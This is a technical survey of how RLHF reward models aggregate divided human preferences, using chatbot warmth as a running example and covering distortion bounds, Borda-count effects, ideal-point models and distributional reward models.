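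Their model scales each user's values to lie between 0 and 1. A user chooses answer A over answer B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where k sets how reliably votes follow values. If each user votes once and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k)/(1 − e^−k).

When k is 2, users choose the best answer over the worst only 88% of the time, and the limit is 1.31, which means a loss of up to 24% of the achievable utility. When k is 5, they choose the best answer 99% of the time, and the limit is 2.53, a loss of up to about 60%. The limit rises with k because if people always vote for the answer they value more, we can't tell from their votes how strongly they feel.

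The proof uses a population much like the strong-minority case. A small group gets great value from one particular answer, and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the group so that voters split evenly on every pair of answers. The votes are then the same whichever answer the small group values, so no method can identify that answer except by luck.

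Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, standard RLHF's worst-case distortion is always above this limit but never above the limit's square, which is 1.72 when k is 2. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with k.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this happens. Suppose k is 5, and 97% of users value answer A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The mean utility is 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B, and A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons. But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are against C. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 3.2%, so B gets a higher score than A. If the reference model almost never gives C, training can do little except shift probability between A and B. It shifts probability toward B, even though B's mean utility is less than a sixth of A's.

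This example depends on raters mostly comparing answers that the chatbot hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, as they often do in practice.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback trains the chatbot so that no other permitted chatbot would beat it in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible worst case, with or without a reference model. But it wouldn't help in the strong-minority case, because it also relies on the votes, and 51% of them favour the warm answer.

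Typical losses may be well below the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one vote per person from real ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which fell to 1.08 when the method could serve different groups different coffees. Aouad and colleagues simulated users with language models matched to real people, and found that standard training produced rankings that differed from mean utility on about 12% of pairs. Neither study examined tone, but both suggest that a single score usually tracks mean utility fairly well, though sometimes poorly.

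These results mostly assume that a reward model can give each answer any score, but real reward models apply what they learn from one answer to many others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case of this in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that Bradley–Terry training can then rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the other, which Borda count on its own never does. The model uses the same weight on warmth for every answer, so votes on other pairs could push that weight to a value that misranks a pair on which everyone agrees.

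The proof shows only that such failures are possible, and it treats the features as fixed, while a neural network learns its own features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for the same kind of weighted sum. On synthetic and real data, the algorithm contradicts unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry training does.

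## When averaging produces a middling tone

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that Borda count smooths over sharp disagreement, which could make chatbots feel like "the safe average". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) instead argues that if 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, training will favour directness. Either can happen, depending on the data developers collect and how raters choose. The earlier examples leave no room for a compromise because in them an answer either has warmth or lacks it.

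### Ideal points

Let x be the warmth of an answer, from 0 (cold) to 1 (effusive). Each rater has an ideal point t, the amount of warmth they like best, and an answer loses value for them as it moves away from t in either direction. A simple version is

loss = (x − t)².

The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced ideal points to the study of preferences, and *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applied them to reward models.

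Suppose half the raters have an ideal point of 0.2 for warmth and half have one of 0.8. Between those points, a little more warmth pleases the second group and displeases the first, so warmth has opposite valence for them. Outside that range the groups agree, since both find 0.1 too cold and 0.9 too warm. The table shows which tones score highest with this population under different conditions.

| What developers collect | How raters behave | Highest-scoring tones |
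|---|---|---|
| Numerical ratings | Loss grows as the square of the distance | 0.5 |
| Numerical ratings | Loss grows in proportion to the distance | Everything from 0.2 to 0.8, equally |
| Numerical ratings | Loss rises steeply, then levels off | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Comparisons of answers spread evenly from 0 to 1 | No noise | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Comparisons of answers spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Squared loss, with many errors in close choices | 0.5 |
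| Comparisons of answers spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 | No noise | All of them, equally |
| Comparisons of answers spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 | No noise | 0.2 |

### Ratings and comparisons

If raters give each answer a number, developers can fit the scores by least squares, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the result converges to mean utility. With squared loss, a warmth of 0.5 is the best single tone for this population on average, although it is nobody's favourite. Its mean loss is 0.09, compared with 0.18 at either ideal point or when each user gets one of the two ideal tones at random.

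This result depends on the shape of the loss. The middle is 0.3 away from every rater's ideal, while either ideal point is exactly right for half the raters and 0.6 away for the rest. The middle has the lower average loss only if a rater's loss at a distance of 0.3 is less than half the loss at 0.6. Under squared loss, it is a quarter. If raters dislike any noticeable departure from their ideal about equally, either ideal point is better than the middle because it satisfies half of them and the middle satisfies nobody.

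Comparisons give a different result when raters always choose the answer closer to their ideal point. Any two answers between 0.2 and 0.8 split the vote evenly, because one camp wants the cooler answer and the other wants the warmer one. The ideal points, 0.2 and 0.8, score higher than the answers between them because of comparisons with answers outside that range. Everyone prefers 0.2 to anything colder, so it gets all the votes in those comparisons and half the votes in the rest. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its Borda count is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, and 0.8 has the same count.

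The middle tone has a Borda count of only 0.5. Against an answer at 0.1, for example, it loses the votes of the cooler camp, which finds 0.1 nearly ideal. Comparison training would therefore score the middle below both ideal points, even where squared loss makes it the best tone on average. The shape of the loss doesn't matter, because a rater who makes no errors reveals only which answer is closer to their ideal.

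Averaging produces a middling tone only if the two camps' ideal points are fairly far apart. If the ideal points are symmetrical around 0.5 and no more than a third of the scale apart, every tone from one to the other gets the same Borda count, and the reward model gives them all the same reward.

### Why noisy choices favour the middle

In the ideal-point model that Chen and colleagues describe, raters make more errors when two answers are almost equally far from their ideal. With squared loss and the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of choosing x over y is

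σ(k[(y − t)² − (x − t)²]),

where a larger k means fewer errors.

Suppose k = 10 and raters compare the middle tone with a cooler tone at 0.2. Raters in the cooler camp lose only 0.09 from the middle tone, so they choose it by mistake 29% of the time. Raters in the warmer camp lose 0.36 from the cooler tone and 0.09 from the middle one, so they choose the middle 94% of the time. The middle tone gets 61% of the votes overall. Because the raters' choices are noisy, the votes partly reflect how strongly each camp prefers one tone over the other, and the warmer camp has the stronger preference for this pair.

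Across all answers from 0 to 1, the middle then has a Borda count of 0.59 and each ideal point has 0.48. When raters make fewer errors, the highest-scoring tones move away from the middle. If k is 40, raters choose their own ideal over the middle 97% of the time, and the highest-scoring tones are near 0.3 and 0.7. If raters make no errors, those tones are at 0.2 and 0.8.

At the other extreme, choices are very noisy and σ is almost straight. Gölz and colleagues explain that the curve of σ is the only reason votes don't reveal average utility. Very noisy comparisons therefore rank tones in nearly the same order as ratings do, though developers need many more votes to detect that order.

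Only errors that are more common in close choices have this effect. If raters clicked the wrong button 10% of the time on every pair, all the win rates would move towards 50% by the same proportion, and the two ideal points would still rank highest.

### When the middle wins every vote

Comparisons can favour the middle even without noise if some raters prefer it. Suppose 40% of raters rank the tones warm, neutral, cold, another 40% rank them cold, neutral, warm, and the remaining 20% put neutral first. Neutral beats warm 60 to 40, because the raters who put cold first also prefer neutral to warm. It beats cold by the same margin, although four in five raters put another tone first.

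If the neutral raters split evenly between warm and cold, a single set of scores fits all these votes exactly, with neutral ahead of both other tones by ln 1.5, or 0.41. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when one set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the votes, fully optimised RLHF chooses the answer that wins every head-to-head comparison. RLHF with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model comes close to this. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1 and the reference model uses the three tones equally often, the trained chatbot would be neutral 97% of the time.

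A middling tone may or may not be a bad outcome, depending on how much the warm and cold camps value it. Suppose each camp values its favourite tone at 1 and its least favourite at 0, and the neutral raters value neutral at 1 and the other tones at 0. Neutral has the highest mean utility as long as both camps value it above 0.25. Below that, most people would get a tone they find nearly as bad as the worst one, and ratings would favour warm or cold. The common complaint about a compromise nobody wants fits this case best. The votes would be exactly the same in both cases.

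The example follows from a theorem Duncan Black published in 1948, which *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) summarizes. If options lie along a line and each voter has a single favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it, majority voting selects the median voter's favourite. In the 40/40/20 population, the median rater wants a neutral tone. When the raters split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, there is no single median, so every pair between those points ends in a tie.

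Even a slight imbalance between the two camps breaks the tie. If 51% of raters want 0.2 and 49% want 0.8, noiseless comparisons rank 0.2 first, while ratings with squared loss move the best tone only from 0.5 to 0.494. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves a similar result for any number of groups, each with one favourite answer and no preference among the others. If one group is even slightly larger than the rest, fully optimised RLHF always gives that group's answer.

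The prediction that a 60% majority will get direct answers is therefore right if raters form two separate camps and choose reliably. If directness varies by degree, with the camps again at 0.2 and 0.8, very noisy choices would instead favour a compromise at about 0.44, slightly on the majority's side of the midpoint. A middling result is also likely if many raters have moderate tastes. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) reports that in several common kinds of simulated population, central options tend to rank high and extreme ones seldom come first.

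### Which tones the compared answers contain

Developers can change which tone the reward model prefers by changing which answers the same raters compare. With two equal camps and no noise, answers with warmth between 0.2 and 0.8 all get the same score if raters see nothing outside that range. Adding colder answers raises the score of an answer at 0.2, because both camps prefer it to the colder ones. Answers at 0.5 and 0.8 don't gain, because the camps split between them and the colder answers. If the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, the Borda count at 0.2 rises to 0.625, while the counts at 0.5 and 0.8 stay at 0.5. The reward model would learn to prefer a cool tone because developers had included some very cold answers and no effusive ones.

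Adding another answer to the comparison can also make a middling tone outrank the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours that applies equally to tone. Three raters rank the tones warm, neutral, cold, and two rank them neutral, cold, warm. Warm beats each of the others by three votes to two. But Borda count adds up every rater's pairwise preferences, and because all five prefer neutral to cold, neutral gets seven wins, warm six and cold two. Neutral therefore comes first, though it would lose to warm without the cold answer.

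Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this kind of sensitivity by training reward models on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. At first, descriptions about romance got the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates of some descriptions, those about art did. A modified method that gives less weight to similar descriptions kept the scores roughly stable. The raters were simulated and the test concerned content rather than tone, but a dataset with many similarly warm answers could have the same problem.

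Votes on two answers with the same tone can't show whether raters like warmth, dislike it or are divided over it, because the formula multiplies each rater's coefficient on warmth by a difference of zero. The model can still learn about accuracy or length from these votes.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training fits the preferences on the pairs that raters compared, weighted by how often each pair appears. If developers compared warm answers only with warm answers and plain ones only with plain ones, adding five points to every warm answer's score would not change any prediction about the data. The score gap between warm and plain answers would then depend on how the reward model generalises from other features. If 90% of pairs match in tone, the other 10% determine what the model learns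 about tone, and a few unusual comparisons could have a large effect.

The reward model also has to be able to score a moderate amount of warmth highest, which it can't do if its score can only rise or fall steadily with warmth. For the two equal camps, the best such score stays the same at every level of warmth. If 60% of raters preferred a warmth of 0.2, the score would fall as warmth increased and be highest for an answer at 0, which is colder than anyone wants. A neural network can learn a score that peaks in the middle, but it needs comparisons on both sides of the peak.

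### Experiments on split populations

Several researchers have trained a single score on deliberately mixed preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues, for example, used options numbered from 0 to 1 and two equally common types of rater. Both types valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, one type valued options at twice their number and the other valued them at zero, so mean utility kept rising with the option's number across the whole range. But the learned scores closely followed Borda count (an option's average win rate against the others), which falls from 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The score therefore ranked a good option that nobody rejected above a divisive one with slightly higher mean utility. This result is close to the "safe average".

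Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) reported a more one-sided result in *MiCRo*. They pooled comparisons made under different criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour, and left out training pairs on which all the criteria agreed. A single score trained on the RPR dataset then picked the right answer 88% of the time for humour, 84% for storytelling and 33% for scientific rigour. Random choice would have been right about half the time on each, but this model scored the less rigorous answer higher in two thirds of the rigour comparisons. A mixture of several scores, with a few labelled examples to help choose between them, reached 91% for humour and 81% for rigour.

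The researchers also prove that when groups differ, a single Bradley–Terry score has an error that no amount of model capacity can remove, but the proof doesn't determine whose taste the score will follow. The training data seem to matter a lot. A single score trained on HelpSteer2 reached 87% for humour and 90% for rigour on the same test set, so having only one score doesn't by itself explain the lopsided result. The experiment also mixed different criteria rather than different people's preferences, and it excluded pairs on which the criteria agreed, which made the conflict sharper than in ordinary data.

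Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying tone in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters in three equal groups and collected 971 comparisons. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed answers, and the third technical and formal answers. A single score matched one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' choices 40% and 41% of the time. Using separate scores for three clusters of raters raised these figures to between 64% and 73%.

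The evidence that this result is one-sided is weak. The single score agreed with only 47% of choices overall, which is worse than chance, so it may have generalized poorly to new raters. The paper calls the favoured group a majority, although each group had 20 members. It also doesn't identify which style that group preferred. The technical answers were between the concise and detailed ones in length, so the preferred style could have been either a compromise on length or one of the extremes.

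Chen and colleagues made an image dataset in which two groups of users preferred different colour filters. At the highest proportion of filtered images, a model that assumed a single group predicted 75.4% of choices correctly, while one that allowed for several groups predicted 95.2%. But on human judgments of Reddit summaries, allowing five groups instead of one raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that most of the disagreement had been removed because raters were given strict instructions and kept only if they agreed with the researchers collecting the data. Developers who want to know whether a population is split over tone would have to avoid such instructions and rater selection.

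The worked examples also assume that a reward model learns the correct win rates, which may not happen on subjective requests. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers could be right. None of these experiments varied warmth by degrees, so they don't directly test whether a population divided over warmth would get a moderate tone or the tone one side prefers.

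## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A scalar reward model may give the same score to an answer that everyone finds acceptable and to one that half the raters love and half dislike. A distributional reward model could distinguish them because it also predicts how much people differ in how they value an answer. However, such models detect disagreement only weakly, and the spreads they predict can also come from careless votes or too little data.

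### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning changes only the last layer of an ordinary reward model, so that it outputs several numbers for each answer. In the mean-and-variance version, these are a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a normal distribution of the values that different raters might place on the answer. (Here σ is a number, not the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.)

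The model treats a vote as if someone drew one value at random for each answer and picked the answer with the higher value. The difference between the draws has mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². Answer A therefore wins with probability Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)), and when a rater has chosen A, the loss is

−log Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)).

Raters don't report a spread, so the model has to infer it from patterns of wins and losses. Suppose a good answer has a mean of 2, a bad one has a mean of −2, and both have a spread of 0.5. A third answer with a mean of 0 and the same spread would beat the bad answer 99.8% of the time and the good one 0.2% of the time. With a spread of 3, it would beat the bad answer only 74% of the time, but it would beat the good one 26% of the time. A warm answer that some raters love and others can't stand would have this kind of record. So would an answer that raters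 find hard to judge, since anonymous votes can look the same whether raters have opposite preferences or are choosing at random.

If two answers have the same mean score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever their spreads. So when raters divide evenly between a warm answer and a plain one, the model can't infer either answer's spread from that vote. It can learn the warm answer's spread only from comparisons with other answers, or from similar answers to other prompts.

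The categorical version replaces the normal curve with a set of evenly spaced values. Developers choose the values, ten in the researchers' experiments, and the model assigns a probability to each. The chance that A wins is the total probability of the combinations in which A's value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the chance the model gave to the rater's choice. This version can represent two camps by putting half the probability on a low value and half on a high one.

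### How much of the variation the text explains

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a measure called r²:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance).

If r² is 1, the prompt and answer fully determine the value, and every rater agrees on it. The lower r² is, the more of the variation comes from hidden context.

The researchers first tried the method on the artificial options described earlier, where two types of rater agreed about every option below 0.8 and disagreed about those above it. The model predicted wide spreads only for options above 0.8, which was correct. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, using labels for helpfulness, labels for harmlessness, or both.

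| Labels in the training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two aims lowered r² in both versions, as expected. But the researchers had made the conflict between the aims more severe than it was in the original dataset. There, most of the prompts labelled for harmlessness were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could guess from the prompt which aim the rater had followed. To prevent this, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data under the opposite aim. The test therefore shows that the method can detect a severe conflict between labels, which is easier than detecting ordinary differences in taste.

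The absolute size of r² is hard to interpret. If the assumptions of the mean-and-variance version hold and the means are normally distributed, an r² of 0.89 implies that two raters would agree on 85% of randomly paired answers (½ + arcsin(r²)/π). In the original HH-RLHF data, researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of pairs. One reason for the difference is that raters compare answers to the same prompt, which are more alike than answers picked at random. Another is that scores are comparable only within a prompt, so a model could raise the variance of the means, and therefore r², without changing any prediction.

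The two versions aren't comparable with each other either. The researchers trained the categorical version with a small bonus for spreading probability widely, which may partly explain its lower figures. It is more useful to compare datasets within one version.

### What two-way votes leave undetermined

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that votes can't determine the scale of the means and spreads. Doubling every mean and every spread would leave all the predicted win rates the same, so a spread of 2 is large or small only relative to the other numbers in the same model.

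Even with the scale fixed, a prompt with only two answers gives the model one vote share from which to estimate both the gap between the means and the relative size of the two spreads. Comparing every pair among four answers would give six vote shares for six unknowns, but many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt. The model then has to infer the missing information from what it learned on other prompts.

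The spread learned this way may add little. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2, its predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated. A model of the same kind trained on MultiPref picked the better answer 73.2% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers solve this by also asking raters whether each answer clears a low bar for quality and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of raters say an answer clears the low bar and 50% say it clears the high one, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 2 and a spread of 2. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is 1 and the spread is about 4.

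Raters' own answers to these questions would help show how much they differ. But preference datasets rarely contain them, so Fang and colleagues took the labels from an existing reward model or from AI judges. With labels from the reward model, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose to 82.1%. Some of this gain may come from that model's knowledge of what makes a good answer. A spread learned from such labels may also reflect how hard it is to predict another model's verdict rather than how much people disagree.

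### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues used every rater's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. In their mean-and-variance model, the label depends on the difference between a rater's values for the two answers. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. The model predicts the share of raters who will choose each label, and training brings the predicted shares closer to the real ones.

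Graded labels are most useful when the average difference is zero, because two-way votes then split evenly whatever the spread. If the difference has a spread of 3, the model predicts that 31% of raters will strongly prefer each answer and 13% will declare a tie. If the spread is 0.5, it predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences.

The researchers also took into account that the same rater judges both answers. Two similar answers will tend to please or annoy the same people, so the variance of the difference becomes

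σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB,

where ρ is the correlation between raters' values for the two answers. Zhang and colleagues set ρ equal to the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant that they tuned. They used it only in training.

For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model that predicts the share of raters who will give each rating from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive an answer is by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The result is highest when half the raters are predicted to give a 1 and half a 5, and zero when either share is zero. For the mean-and-variance model, they looked for pairs in which the gap between the means was small compared with the spreads.

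The next table compares these models with scalar ones. Accuracy is how often the answer a model ranked higher was the one a rater chose. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a strongly divisive pair of answers as more divisive than a pair on which raters agreed, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
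|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model with graded labels detected disagreement better than the scalar models without losing accuracy. The original loss from distributional preference learning, which ignores ties and strength of preference, did much worse at picking the preferred answer. Each test set contained fewer than 100 strongly divisive pairs, so the detection scores have a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05. The best distributional models are clearly ahead of the scalar ones, but the order among the distributional models is less certain.

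Even the highest detection score, 0.648, is modest in practice. If developers flagged the 20% of pairs that seemed most divisive, they would catch roughly 35% of the strongly divisive ones, assuming that the model's measure is normally distributed among both the strongly divisive pairs and the rest. About a quarter of the flagged pairs would be strongly divisive, compared with about 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

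Predictions of disagreement in other kinds of ratings have similar limits. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that predicted variance had a rank correlation of about 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual variance of people's ratings. The predictions clustered in the middle, so they understated the difference between items that people agreed on and items that divided them. Models that predicted only the variance tended to fit noise, so models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often did better.

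### Can the predicted scores show two camps?

A mean and a standard deviation can't show whether raters split into opposing groups. If half of them rate a warm answer 1 and half rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal curve with those values peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave.

Several recent models allow other shapes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents one that can predict several peaks. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) uses quantiles, which are the values below which given shares of the scores fall. In the example above, the quantiles would be 1 below the 50% mark and 5 above it, so both camps would be visible.

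A quantile model is trained with an uneven penalty. For the 90% quantile, the penalty for predicting too low is nine times the penalty for predicting too high by the same amount. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use such a model to produce an interval that should contain the true score a chosen share of the time. They can guarantee this on average over all answers. Their guarantee for each individual answer assumes that its scores have a single peak, so it doesn't cover an answer that one group of users scores high and another scores low.

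Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, criticise fixed categories as too coarse and point out that quantile models can predict quantiles in the wrong order. They instead use diffusion, which is better known from image generators. They add random noise to known scores and train a small network to remove it, given a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which can have any number of peaks.

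The researchers also checked whether HelpSteer2's individual ratings split into opposing groups. For 43% of answers, the helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, and for 28% they formed separate clusters. But each answer had only three to five ratings, and gaps between so few ratings can easily arise by chance. For example, if raters choose 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30%, the distribution has a single peak, yet three independent ratings would leave a gap, as 1, 3 and 4 do, about 41% of the time.

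The diffusion model predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed. It predicted them for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. False alarms are frequent, and with the dataset's overall mix of answers, a prediction of several peaks raises the probability that ratings are at least two points apart only from 43% to 53%.

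On another test, the model's predicted distribution of helpfulness ratings was 0.80 points away from the real one, measured by how far the ratings would have to move on average to turn one into the other. Using the dataset's overall distribution as the prediction for every answer gave a distance of 1.03. The model therefore learns something about individual answers, but its predictions are still far from the real ratings. For correctness ratings, the overall distribution was closer to the real one than the model's prediction was on two of the three measures the researchers tried.

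Wang and colleagues trained another version on choices between two answers. This data contains no scores, so they assigned a target of 0.5 to each winning answer and −0.5 to each losing one. If a certain kind of answer wins half its comparisons, its targets form two peaks even if every rater chose by flipping a coin, so the peaks from this version aren't evidence that raters are split into camps.

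### Disagreement and scarce data

A reward model's score can also be uncertain because the model was trained on few similar answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues say their method isn't meant to measure this uncertainty, which shrinks as developers collect more data. If people disagree about an answer, the spread of predicted scores should stay wide even with unlimited votes.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to measure how uncertain a reward model's scores are because of scarce data. A common method is to train several reward models, or several final layers, from different random starting points. They should give similar scores to familiar kinds of answers and different scores where the votes provide little information. Another method is to calculate how much the final layer's weights could vary and still fit the votes. No method was consistently best, and the results depended heavily on the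 starting language model.

Developers could estimate both kinds of uncertainty by training several distributional models and using a standard identity:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means.

Suppose five models each predict a standard deviation of 2 for an answer's score, and their predicted means have a variance of 0.25. The total variance is 4.25, of which 4 comes from differences between votes and 0.25 from the models' differing estimates of the average. More votes would reduce only the 0.25.

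Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 treats a wide spread mainly as a warning that the reward model may be wrong, because the researchers want to stop chatbots from exploiting its mistakes. Pan and colleagues take a wide interval as a sign that the score is unreliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, 2026) also treat the spread as the reward model's uncertainty. They recommend quantiles or a mixture of normal curves where one normal curve fits badly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* presents the spread both as the model's confidence and as a way to capture disagreement among annotators.

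Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, predict a normal distribution of scores for each answer and measure an answer's uncertainty by how much its distribution overlaps with those of other answers. When they randomly reversed a growing share of the training labels, uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model grew confident in the reversed preferences. Uncertainty was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, which differed from the training data. High uncertainty could therefore mean either conflicting labels or unfamiliar text. Randomly reversed labels also resemble careless voting more than disagreement between two groups with stable tastes.

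Results that seem to validate a spread can be ambiguous in the same way. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers' predicted scores were hardest to separate, accuracy on one test of helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. The model may have lacked information about the answers in those comparisons, or people may have disagreed about which answer was better, in which case any prediction would often have been wrong.

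A wide spread of scores for tone can come from too little data or from disagreement among people, and the remedies differ. A sympathetic answer in Welsh might get a wide spread because the training data contained little Welsh, and developers could fix this by collecting more votes. If a sympathetic answer in English gets a wide spread because people disagree about sympathy, more votes would not narrow it, and developers would have to decide what to train towards.

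### What a spread for each answer leaves out

Suppose raters disagree so much over warmth that the scores for two warm answers each have a standard deviation of 2. One answer also contains slightly better advice, so its mean score is 0.5 higher and every rater prefers it. A model that treats the two scores as independent predicts that the better answer will win only 57% of the time, since Φ(0.5/√8) is 0.57. This is too low because a rater who dislikes warmth marks down both answers, so the dislike cancels out in the comparison, but the formula counts it as two separate sources of disagreement.

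Training on many such pairs of equally warm answers would push the model towards narrow spreads, even if people disagree sharply about warmth. To predict a 97% win when the means differ by 0.5, the model would need spreads of about 0.19 instead of 2.

Zhang and colleagues' correction wouldn't solve this. They infer the correlation from the share of ties, and a pair has no ties when everyone prefers the same answer. The model would therefore set the correlation to zero when it should be close to 1.

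The random-slopes model avoids the problem by attaching the spread to a feature instead of an answer. If raters' coefficients on warmth have a spread of s, and the two answers have warmth xA and xB, the disagreement over the pair has a spread of

s × |xA − xB|.

This is zero for two equally warm answers. Treating the answers as independent would give s × √(xA² + xB²), which is well above zero if both are warm. But researchers can use random slopes only for features they have already chosen or discovered, while a distributional reward model needs only the text.

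A spread for the whole answer doesn't identify which feature divides people. If a long, warm answer in bullet points has a wide spread, the cause might be its length, its warmth or its format. Zhang and colleagues had to read examples to find out what their model was detecting. They used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, by how divisive five chatbots' answers seemed, then examined the top 50. In 21 cases, some chatbots complied while others refused, and in eight the request was ambiguous. The researchers were looking for these two causes, so tone could have played a part in the other cases.

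None of the experiments described here varied tone on its own. Developers could score the same advice with and without a sympathetic sentence and compare the predicted spreads. To check the predictions, they would need repeated ratings of both versions from the same people.

The difference could be very small. Fang and colleagues explain that the Bradley–Terry formula is equivalent to adding an independent random error, with a standard deviation of about 1.28, to each answer's value. The largest spread found for a tone feature in the studies described earlier was 0.41, for assertive hedging on Arena. Adding that disagreement would raise an answer's total spread from 1.28 to 1.35, or about 5%. A model whose predictions bunch in the middle would probably miss the change.

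## What to train towards once the disagreement is known

To set a chatbot's warmth, developers who knew exactly how much people disagree over it would still have to decide whether to favour the average user or the least satisfied ones, and whether to give everyone the same tone.

Suppose 70% of users have an ideal warmth of 0.2 and 30% have an ideal of 0.8, and each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. The table shows what would result from several policies if training carried them out exactly.

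| What developers aim for | Warmth of answers | Loss in cool camp | Loss in warm camp | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes, if raters make no errors | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.108 |
| Highest average value | 0.38 | 0.032 | 0.176 | 0.076 |
| Highest value at the tenth percentile of users | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Highest value for the worse-off camp | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both tones, mixed at random 70 to 30 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.252 | 0.151 |
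| Each user's preferred tone | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each user their preferred tone is clearly best, but developers then have to find out what each user prefers.

### Risk-averse training

With a distributional reward model, developers can rank answers by a low percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest this as a safeguard when raters have followed conflicting aims. An answer that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by another then gets a low score.

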